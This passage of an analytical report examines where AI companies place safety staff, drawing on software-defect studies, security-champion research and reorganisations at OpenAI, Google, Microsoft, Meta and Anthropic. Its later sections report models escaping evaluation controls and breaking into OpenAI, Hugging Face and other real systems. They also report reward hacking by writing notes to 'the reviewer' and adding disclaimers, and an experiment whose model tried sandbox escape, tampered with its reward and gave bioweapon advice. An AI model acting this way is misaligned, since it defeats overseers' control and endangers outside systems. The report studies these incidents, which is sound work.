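The researchers then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, ranging from banking systems to medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers time their work by the minute and record the stages at which each fault was introduced and removed. The median team had six people and the median project lasted two months, so they were much closer in size to the email agent than to the large 1970s systems behind Boehm's curve.

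Faults found late often took somewhat longer to resolve than those found early, but far less than a hundred times as long. The median coding fault took 10 minutes in code review and 16 in acceptance testing, when users try the product. The median requirements fault took 13 minutes in a requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The times varied so much from fault to fault that only one of the increases was statistically distinct. Faults from the planning stage took three times as long in unit testing as in the requirements review, 24 minutes compared with 8. If late repairs in the example also took three times as long as early ones, early involvement would save 2.15 days instead of 2.85.

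The lack of a large effect is more convincing because the way Menzies and colleagues measured time can exaggerate how long late faults take to remove. They divided all the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of faults removed, and a long test may reveal only a few.

But this is weaker evidence against early involvement than it may seem, because the teams already practised it. Under their method, developers check their own work at each stage and then inspect each other's, and the teams removed 44% of faults before anyone began coding. The study therefore shows how long late faults take to fix in teams that look for faults early, and the early checks may be why the late faults were quick to fix. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about projects that used other methods, and they disclose that two of them worked for the institute that developed this one. They also had no data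 from after delivery and did not distinguish severe faults from minor ones. About a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation.

The researchers counted minutes of work, not the calendar days that determine a release date. A half-hour repair can delay a release by a week if the builder is busy or the evaluation has to run again. In the model, the second review can take nearly as much effort as the rework, but Menzies and colleagues' figures are of little use for estimating how long a team waits for that review.

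The result is even harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary software, a developer can usually find the faulty lines and change them, but a model's bad behaviour can seldom be traced to a specific part of the model. Given Ferreira's estimates for Gemini, two faults found on the same afternoon could take vastly different amounts of work to fix, depending on whether a filter is enough or the model needs another round of post-training. When a team finds a fault might therefore matter less than what kind of repair it needs.

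A team near its deadline may also choose a quicker repair. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that a short repair time can reflect a quick and dirty fix. For an AI product, this might be a filter in front of a model that still behaves badly, and the team would then record the late fault as taking almost no time to fix.

Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that late changes to the basic architecture of a complex system may still be very expensive, even when the smaller components built on it are easy to change. The model underneath an AI product seems similar to that architecture, and the product's features to the components. If this comparison is right, starting early matters most for safety engineers who work with the people training the model. A feature team could often wait until the first working build to involve a safety engineer.

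### When the faults get fixed and the habits stay

In the model, p, the chance of a fault, is fixed. Early involvement might lower p over time, because builders who work with a safety engineer may learn to make fewer mistakes. In software security, at least, learning does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can Security Become a Routine?*, followed an agile software group during and after a visit from security consultants, who tested the product, reported its vulnerabilities and trained the developers.

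The developers understood security better afterwards, but they dealt with the vulnerabilities while stabilising the product and went on developing new features as before. The group members admitted that something ought to change, yet they defended the organisational structure that prevented it. The consultants' visit may therefore have removed some faults from the current product, but there is little reason to expect fewer in the next one.

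This indirectly supports embedding, because the consultants were outsiders who left, whereas an embedded engineer would still be there when the team planned its next feature. Poller and colleagues studied what the developers understood and how they worked, but did not compare consultants with embedded staff. An embedded engineer could easily get the same result if the team came to see them as the person who handles safety bugs before a release.

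Türpe, Kocksch and Poller report on a year with a development team in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* They found that a penetration test, in which experts attack a product to find ways in, can show developers how much they have neglected. They are less sure what lasting benefit the test has. Türpe and Poller (2017) argue that security in Scrum requires substantial work that teams can't do through bug fixing or quality assurance alone. They name collaboration between Scrum teams and security experts as a promising research subject, which suggests that they did not consider the subject settled.

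Somebody still has to give this work a place in the backlog, and Inger Anne Tøndel, a security researcher, has studied how that happens. Because a team has to decide which security activities are worth doing, Tøndel, Cruzes and colleagues (2019), in *The Security Intention Meeting Series*, propose a series of meetings to make a project's security decisions visible. *Influencing the security prioritisation of an agile software development project*, a longitudinal case study from 2022, examines what helps or hinders teams in prioritising security. It assumes that experts in agile companies have to gain influence by working with and supporting teams, because prescribing activities doesn't suit teams that manage themselves. *Prioritisation of security an agile software development projects*, a thesis based on this research, recommends holding regular prioritisation meetings and teaching security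 experts how to influence priorities.

This research measures the priority that teams give to security, which comes before any of the three benefits. A team can put a test at the top of the backlog and find nothing. But an engineer whose tests the team keeps postponing will not catch many faults, and if the share caught, s, falls below 18% in the original example, the team would have released sooner without the engineer. That share may depend as much on the Product Owner as on the engineer's skill, although the model makes it look like a measure of skill.

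### Security staff in 211 companies

Studies of single teams can't show whether a pattern is common, and the best data on that for software security come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Since 2008, assessors have interviewed about 20 people at each participating company and recorded which security activities the company carries out, using a list that now has 121. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed 322 of these assessments, covering 211 companies with about 675,000 developers. They focused on 43 activities that development teams perform themselves and sorted them into preventing vulnerabilities, detecting them and responding to them after release.

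The companies tended to adopt prevention slightly later than detection. Only 2 of the 12 most common activities were preventive. Of the assessments since 2015, 86% found that the company used outside penetration testers, but only 29% found design reviews for high-risk applications. Reviews of particular security features were nearly as common as penetration tests. These companies cared enough about security to have a dedicated group for it and undergo a lengthy assessment, so less committed companies were probably slower to move security work earlier.

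Weir and colleagues suggest that managers find it easier to pay for detection because a company can count the vulnerabilities it has detected but not the ones it has prevented. Once managers have figures from detection, they can use them to argue for prevention. This may have happened between 2015 and 2020, when the use of preventive activities roughly doubled and the use of detection rose by about 30%. An AI safety engineer who wants a place in early planning could try the same approach, starting by recording how much time and money the team loses to faults found late.

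A companion article, *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* by Weir, Migues and Williams, addresses the question of embedding more closely. Some of the companies have what BSIMM calls a "satellite", a group of developers, testers and others in the product teams who take an interest in security and often act as its champions. The number of activities the central security group performed correlated more strongly with the combined size of the satellite and the central group (0.69) than with the size of the central group alone (0.56). The researchers recommend that companies build the largest satellite they can.

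The recommendation goes well beyond the data. The article claims that the relationship explains 69% of the variation between companies, but a correlation of 0.69 explains only about 48%. Large companies also have more security staff and carry out more security activities, and the number of developers alone has a correlation of 0.49 with the number of activities. The ratio of developers to security staff, which makes some allowance for size, has a correlation of 0.25. Taken literally, even that counts against the recommendation, since companies with more developers per specialist carried out more activities. Creating and training a satellite are themselves among the activities counted, which makes the relationship partly circular. The median company had no satellite at all, so the researchers were comparing a minority of companies with the rest.

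A more basic difficulty is that BSIMM records what companies do but not how well it works. Weir and colleagues infer that the most common activities are probably the most cost-effective, because leading companies have chosen them. Gary McGraw, who helped found the project, is more cautious in *BSIMM*, describing it as a reflection of software security, not a how-to guide. A company could score well on a long list of activities and still ship a dangerous product. BSIMM therefore can't show that embedded staff find more faults or find them earlier, or that customers are safer.

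For evidence on harm after release, Weir and colleagues cite research by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson using data from 2,386 healthcare organisations. Security investments made before an incident were associated with fewer security failures and longer intervals before the next breach than investments made in response to one. This research comes closest of any here to measuring harm, but it concerns the security budgets of healthcare organisations. Organisations that invest before they have to may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

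Weir and colleagues also cite a game-theoretic model by Adam Barth and others that supports the opposite view. In the model, a defender who waits for attacks can do about as well as one who prepares for them, as long as the defender learns from all past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest. Waiting seems reasonable for spam or minor misuse of a chatbot, where each attack does little damage and there are plenty to learn from, but it would be a terrible approach if even one attack would do unacceptable damage to the company.

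### Ethicists on medical AI teams

Some evidence comes from people who joined teams building medical AI. In *Embedded ethics* (2022), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues propose that an ethicist be a dedicated member of the development team, or at least attend its meetings regularly. They insist on regular contact from the beginning because developers who call an ethicist only when they see an ethical problem will overlook some. EPLAN invites experts by topic, which has the same weakness.

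The idea has predecessors, including Socio-Technical Integration Research, which Erik Fisher developed to place social scientists and humanists in laboratories. McLennan's group gives the example of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended lab meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-wrote papers. The 2022 article proposes the approach but does not test whether an ethicist's presence leads to better systems.

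*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Munich and their partners have, since 2019, embedded ethicists and social scientists in seven health projects, on subjects from skin disease to care robots. The embedded researchers go to regular team meetings and work in the same place as the developers when they can. They also interview their colleagues, watch them make decisions and check data sets for bias.

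Embedded researchers probably had to be present to find some of the problems they found. In a project on brain implants, they studied the relationship between the neuroscientists and their patients, and noticed gaps in how people understood what should happen when a clinical trial ended. A patient might still have an implant that somebody had to maintain or remove. The researchers concluded that such trials needed exit plans and identified who should help to write them. A reviewer who saw only the finished device could easily have missed this problem, because it wasn't a fault in the device.

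Other findings depended less on having someone embedded in the team. In a medical imaging project, the team tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The performance gap between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, which put old women at a particular disadvantage. A central reviewer with the same models and patient data could have run the same test. Being on the team may have meant that someone ran it sooner, or that the developers took the result more seriously, but the article does not establish either.

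Another of the projects shows why timing can matter. A team of two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in medicine, and considered which facts about a patient it should use. The system needed an estimate of quality of life as well as life expectancy after treatment. Willem and colleagues advise developers to include a variable when in doubt, because removing an unnecessary one later is far less trouble than having left out a necessary one. A team that discovered the omission at a final review might have to collect new data, retrain the model and redesign the screen on which doctors enter the information. Boehm's steep curve is still plausible for this sort of fault, whatever the average for ordinary software.

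The examples suggest that embedded ethicists probably sometimes find problems early, and plausibly find some that others would miss. But the people who did the embedding reported these successes themselves, and all seven projects had embedded researchers, so there was no similar team without them for comparison. The examples also don't show whether patients suffered less harm. Ethicists in research consortia face less commercial pressure than safety engineers at a company with a launch date. McLennan's group expects trouble where large investments give some people much more power than others, and recommends that teams agree at the start on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements between developers and ethicists.

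Developers may welcome the help. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, a focus-group study from January 2026, reports that participants wanted to learn more about AI ethics and suggested including bioethicists on research teams. The study traces that suggestion to earlier theoretical work, including McLennan's, and cites no trial of it. It is useful to know what developers say they want before embedding anyone in their teams, but this doesn't measure how many problems that person will find.

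## How OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have placed their safety staff

The ethicists who joined the Munich health projects published accounts of their daily work. But outsiders mostly learn only who manages the safety staff at the large AI companies, because memos about reorganisations often leak to reporters.

If the safety engineer on the email agent gets a new vice president, they may well attend the same standup and run the same injection tests as before. The change matters later, when they want to hold back the sending feature and somebody above them has to decide whether to support them. Reorganisations are therefore good evidence of who sets safety engineers' priorities, but poor evidence of whether those engineers are embedded in product teams.

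### The teams OpenAI dissolved

In 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised it 20% of its computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as The Next Web recounts. The AGI Readiness team followed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

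A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI then moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving the company.

OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams seem to have had little in common, although The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Superalignment was a technical research team with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. Platformer describes Mission Alignment as a small group that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. Losing Superalignment changed safety research much more than losing Mission Alignment did, a difference that can't be seen by counting dissolved teams.

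The count is an even worse guide to what happened on product teams. None of the three groups appears to have planned its work alongside product features, so a builder at OpenAI might have noticed little difference in sprint planning after they closed. The Safety Systems department, which includes the Safety Engineering team whose job listing appears earlier in this report, survived all three closures. Lilian Weng, who led the department, left in 2024 to co-found another AI company, and Johannes Heidecke replaced her.

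In response to the departures of 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI's public reply did not address where the remaining safety staff should work, but the company offered an argument about this two years later.

### July 2026: the safety teams move under research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment (the work of getting models to behave as their developers intend), became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who had seen the memo, first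 reported the news.

Chen gave two reasons. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that safety work was therefore harder to coordinate than ever. In a separate statement to Wired, he cited an "earlier and more direct role" for safety.

The first problem is coordination and the second is influence. A manager can improve coordination by making sure that an evaluation begins as soon as a training run ends, and that two teams don't build the same test. Safety staff have influence only if their results sometimes change what the company trains or releases. The new structure could easily improve coordination without giving them influence. They would then receive each model and report any problem promptly, but the company would release the model anyway.

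There is still a good case for Chen's plan. Judging by Ferreira's figures for Gemini, a safety engineer can block a phrase quickly, but changing the model may take weeks of somebody else's time. If Glaese's research duties include the teams that train the models, she can put a safety fix on their schedule herself. If safety and research had separate heads, the head of safety would have to ask the head of research for a place on that schedule and compete with everyone else who wanted one.

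The same arrangement explains the critics' worry about leverage. When safety and research have separate managers, a serious disagreement between them has to go to somebody senior to both. Glaese is in charge of both, so she may be able to settle it herself, and her superiors may never hear about it. Whether this is bad depends a lot on Glaese. She has led alignment work, but a structure that relies on one executive's judgement will be less reassuring when somebody else has the job. The Next Web points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

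The move also put safety staff closer to research than to products. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over the ChatGPT business the same week. A safety engineer under Glaese who wants to change a ChatGPT feature still has to persuade people who report to Brockman. Chen's statement covered product and launch decisions as well as models, but his reorganisation helps safety staff most with decisions about models.

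The reshuffle continued for some weeks. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Wired reported, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Even a sensible new structure can do harm while people work out who their manager is, especially if the models are changing faster than before.

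These departures may not all be protests. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI keeps losing its safety leaders, but concedes that there is no direct evidence that the company used Heidecke's exit to trim safety procedures and ship faster. Its more generous explanation is that the industry is immature and the points in development where safety checks are needed keep changing. This is plausible, and it would also explain why Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier. But if companies have to restructure their safety teams every year or two, safety engineers will keep losing the managers who know which of their warnings went unanswered.

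It is too early to tell whether the July reorganisation worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week and acknowledged that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones, but the company must have done nearly all the work on it under the old structure.

The other big event of that month is more informative about where safety staff are needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model for internal use only, running with reduced safeguards.

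A safety engineer on a ChatGPT feature team would have had little chance of preventing this failure, because it happened in the research environment and involved no product. That is a fairly strong argument for having safety staff in the research environment too. It is a weaker argument for having them report to a research executive, since they could work there every day and still report to someone else.

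### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company moved him to a different role in its research organisation in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

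According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The company reportedly called the change "streamlining" ahead of its stock market listing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget has corrected and retitled the article cited earlier for the break-up. In the new version, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), it apologises for inaccurate information and says it understands that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn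 its story when TNW added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, senior specialists are responsible for separate areas of risk, and Scandinaro is not in charge of all of them. According to TNW, he now has a narrower job, working on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The accounts still differ on whether the specialists remain a team. OpenAI can reasonably say they do, since they share a manager, Jain. But Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety, so there may no longer be a leader who works only on catastrophic risk.

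This matters most for dangers that fall between the specialists' areas. A model that can improve its own code and is also very good at breaking into computers may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude from their own tests. Somebody has to combine the two results, and the obvious person used to be the head of Preparedness. Jain could do it, but she has much more to look after.

According to TNW's original article on the change, a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, whereas specialists who work alongside engineers can get a fault fixed. But the article also notes that when one named team makes the judgement, regulators, reporters and employees know whom to hold responsible. TNW worried that senior people in the teams that ship the product would now make that judgement.

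OpenAI's reply weakens both arguments. If the specialists all report to the head of safety, they do not report to product managers, so the fear that builders will overrule them from above is less convincing. But there is also no reason to credit the company with placing them beside the engineers, since "existing teams" could mean teams within the safety department. Neither account describes a biology or cybersecurity specialist joining a product team's planning, so the dispute is poor evidence about embedding, whichever side is right.

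Weeks later, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of its cyber capabilities, the kind of danger the Preparedness team was supposed to detect. Someone at the company could evidently still raise the alarm. TNW rightly warns against drawing conclusions from the order of events, because OpenAI had not said who made the decision. It could have been one of Jain's specialists or top executives still alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face.

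### Google: towards the models, then away

At the beginning of 2024, Google had a responsible innovation team of about 30 people, whose founder, Jen Gennai, had just left her role as its leader. Google split the team and moved 90% of it to Trust and Safety, the central group that fights abuse of the company's services, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The other 10%, about three people, stayed where they were. Trust and Safety was part of the global affairs department, which also handled lobbying and public policy.

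In April 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced a larger change: Google would bring the teams that build its models together in DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and move the responsible-AI teams from Google Research there too. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. These probably included at least part of Gennai's former team.

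Google therefore had some safety staff in the same organisation as the people training the models, and others testing from a central department. Pichai said this would make responsibilities clearer and improve feedback between models, products and users. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features. These are similar to a company-wide definition of done, since a team would have to meet them however close its safety staff were.

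Like Chen two years later, Pichai linked the change to speed. He said the whole reorganisation was meant to simplify decisions and help people work "better and faster". That is an ordinary aim, but safety staff who find extra faults can delay a release.

In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on an internal email it had seen, that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that some of the staff asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, and that Google turned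 them down.

Those requests are better evidence than complaints alone of how seriously staff took the problem, although people may also prefer a research laboratory to a policy department for career reasons. They also show that Google did not move every researcher who might do this kind of work. The press summaries don't name the groups that stayed, so it is less clear how much safety work remained in DeepMind.

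It is also unclear how many of the 90 people were part of the move in April 2024. Some may well have been, since the responsible-AI teams from Google Research went to DeepMind. But DeepMind could have hired others in the meantime, and some of those who arrived in 2024 may have left or changed teams, so Google did not necessarily move the same people in and then out again. Google did reverse its reasoning. In 2024 it wanted responsibility staff close to the models, and in 2026 it said that bringing its responsibility teams closer to each other would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

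The new reason has some merit. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, the people who test models for dangerous knowledge will now be in the same department as the people who see how customers abuse the finished products. Testers could learn which tricks users try, and abuse specialists could learn early what a new model can do. Google builds many products on the same models, and a team outside the product groups may find it easier to apply one standard to all of them.

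However, the testers need to see a model before it becomes a product. Google says the team will continue its work, keep its access to DeepMind and go on publishing outside the company, as Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. If Google keeps that promise, it will largely answer the staff's fear of a narrower view, but formal access is only part of what they had. People in the same organisation as the Gemini builders may hear over lunch about a planned feature that people in another department would have to know enough to ask about.

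The worry about independence is harder to answer. Global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe and that new rules are unnecessary or badly designed. A test showing that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon would be very awkward for that department. Even if its managers never ask anyone to soften a result, they will decide which tests to fund next year and whom to promote.

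OpenAI's critics disliked having safety staff report to research, and Google's staff disliked leaving a research laboratory, but their objections are compatible. Both groups want safety staff who can see a model early and whose managers have no strong reason to prefer good news. OpenAI's arrangement may provide early access but not such managers, and Google's new arrangement risks providing neither.

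Google made the change at a turbulent time for DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) had announced other changes at the laboratory on 5 August. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), complained that Demis Hassabis no longer headed the laboratory and that the leaders of Gemini had left. Others thought Google had to catch up in AI coding. Competitive pressure may have influenced where Google put its responsibility team, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

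The team was due to move in early September 2026, so it is too soon to judge the results. The most useful measure would be how long the testers wait for each new Gemini model after the builders have a working version. If the testers used to get models within days and now get them only shortly before release, the move will have turned them into final reviewers, whatever Google intended.

### Microsoft and Meta: dispersal into product groups

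Microsoft went further than OpenAI or Google in moving such staff towards products. Its ethics and society team had helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In 2022 Microsoft spread most of the team across its product groups, and in 2023 it closed what was left. It kept a central office that sets policy on responsible AI, and it relies on a network of responsible-AI champions.

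On paper, this is the closest of these moves to embedding, because the specialists joined the organisations that build the products. But they also report to those organisations, and after 2023 a specialist who disagreed with a product manager had no ethics and society team to return to for support. The central office can help if it is willing to take up a case from a specialist it doesn't manage.

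Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, which builds products. The move could have brought them into planning much earlier. It could also have turned them into ordinary builders, if their new managers gave them features to deliver.

In 2025 Meta planned to automate most of the risk reviews its products go through before release. This affects the case for embedding safety engineers in product teams as much as any transfer of staff. If software can finish a review in minutes, early involvement loses most of the time savings it had in the model of delay, and a product manager who cares only about the release date has little reason to want a safety engineer on the team.

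But the software can only assess the information it is given about the product. If the builder who introduced batch approval on the email team had described it as just a convenience, an automated reviewer might well have passed it. Automated review therefore makes an embedded engineer less useful for saving time and possibly more useful for finding faults, as long as the company doesn't treat automatic approval as proof that the product has no faults.

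### Safety engineers the reorganisations may have missed

Job advertisements come closer than any of these memos to describing daily work with builders, and they suggest that Chen's reorganization may not have affected some of the most embedded safety engineers. OpenAI lists its API Safety engineers under the product and platform group. Chen's memo moved the "safety teams" under Glaese, but a safety engineer who already reported to a product manager quite possibly kept the same manager. If so, the change that was supposed to give safety an earlier role in product decisions did not apply to the engineers already closest to those decisions.

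The "virtual team" in Google's listing for the Gemini app similarly implies that people from different departments can work together without sharing a boss. Some of the 90 people who moved to global affairs could in principle belong to such a team and work with Gemini's builders every week, if their new managers gave them the time and the builders kept inviting them.

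## Moving product engineers into safety work

The reorganisations at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly moved people who already worked on safety. A company can also give safety work to product engineers. It can reassign them temporarily, make them fix safety problems in the systems they own, or ask someone in each team to become a safety champion. Product engineers know the code and have their colleagues' trust, which a specialist from outside has to earn. But they have feature work to return to, and they may have little experience of looking for harm.

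### Anthropic's reassignments of April 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that roughly 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. The product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

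Anthropic had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access controls could not handle. During the effort, the company let fewer people and programs keep standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also made its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default and its internal services verify each other's identity.

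This is mainly security work, and it probably suits product engineers because much of it is ordinary engineering and they can tell when it is finished, for example by checking that a cluster blocks outbound traffic. The case provides little evidence about whether the same engineers could decide if a flattering model is harmful. The researchers who moved to safeguards may have done work closer to that kind of judgement, but Anthropic did not say how many moved or what they did.

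Some news reports made the reassignments look like a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that the company "is seconding" the engineers, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* also uses the present tense. Both articles came out after most of the teams had gone back. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, correctly says that the engineers began moving in April. Anthropic therefore seems to have stopped most feature work before it had to answer for a public accident, which is more impressive than stopping afterwards. But the only source for the date is the company itself, writing at the end of August, when it had an incentive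 to show foresight.

The exit criteria may be more useful to other companies than the number of engineers. A secondment with a fixed end date ends even if the work is unfinished, whereas exit criteria give engineers who want to return to their features a reason to finish it. Those engineers also have a reason to interpret the criteria generously, so it matters a lot who decides whether a team has met them. Anthropic published neither the criteria nor the names of the people who made that decision. Pausing features probably helped too, because an engineer whose old team still had a launch date would have spent much of the week answering its questions.

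Moving 150 people gave Anthropic far more capacity to deal with the dangers it knew about, but it still had to find the others, and the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The break-ins it disclosed in July all happened in a partner's test environment that had mistakenly been left with internet access. The reassigned engineers could have done everything on their lists without preventing these break-ins. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026 but wasn't found until August. If anyone had noticed it in January, evaluations would quite possibly have been on the list in April.

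Most of the technical changes have probably outlasted the reassignment, because a cluster that blocks traffic by default keeps doing so after the engineer returns to product work. It is less clear what the engineers learned that they then used in product work. The agile group that Poller and colleagues followed learned from its consultants but kept its old habits.

### Owners repair their own training environments

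Anthropic's other project that April concerned how it trains models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the result. The task and its scoring are together called an environment. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

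By spring, Anthropic's teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide each flagged case, and flaws were appearing faster than they were being fixed. The company also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

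In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now meet, while the owners of the environments tested and repaired their own. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. After the July incidents, Anthropic separately stopped using its higher-risk environments to train unreleased models for several weeks.

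Anthropic has some evidence that repairing scoring scripts matters for safety. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Because the training concentrated on bad environments, the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from a mix in which most are sound. It also cannot show that the freeze prevented anything. When Anthropic later looked for the origin of the biased reasoning behind its worst incident, it found no single root cause in training.

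There is a good case for making owners repair their own environments. The person who wrote a task knows what it should teach and can usually tell a clever solution from a cheat. Having to make repairs may also lead owners to write later environments more carefully. But owners may miss their own mistakes, and they want their environments back in the next run. The builder who added batch approval to the email agent would therefore be an excellent person to repair it, but it would be better for someone else to certify the repair.

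Anthropic's separate certification deals with this problem only if the reviewers are reliable. The company found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It did not say whether these reviewers worked with the environments' owners. Reviewers who worked with the owners may have wanted the environment to pass, while outsiders may not have understood the task well enough to see the flaw.

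A made-up example shows how much these dismissals can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that the monitor flags 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. Half of the flags are false alarms, and the reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss one in five of the real problems, 18 flawed environments go back into training because reviewers dismissed the flags, and 10 because the monitor missed them. A better monitor would address the smaller of the two problems. A second person rechecking every dismissed flag would have 108 to review (the 90 false alarms and the 18 mistakes), which seems a reasonable amount of work.

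Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects more collaboration with the owners to make the monitors more precise. Both should help, as long as the owners advise on what the task means and someone else decides whether it passes. The specification and the certification step will probably outlast the freeze's other results, because they apply to environments that didn't exist in April.

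### Safety champions

Few companies can stop most feature work for months, but a champion programme needs only part of one builder's week in each team. The evidence on how such programmes work comes almost entirely from software security, although Microsoft uses champions for responsible AI. Unlike visiting specialists, champions stay with their teams. In a post for SAFECode, an industry group, Beckers, Martin and Ozmore quote a product manager who compares security staff to helicopter parents who "fly in, make a lot of noise" and leave the team to sort out everything they have forbidden.

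SAFECode describes a team that had been failing to report high-risk defects. The team's security champion carried out a risk assessment and helped it choose better components, and within a few months the team was finding and dealing with security problems itself. The result is encouraging, but SAFECode promotes champion programmes and chose the example. There is little research to compare it with. For *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams*, Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2023) found only 11 primary studies, from which they drew 32 actions for setting up a programme.

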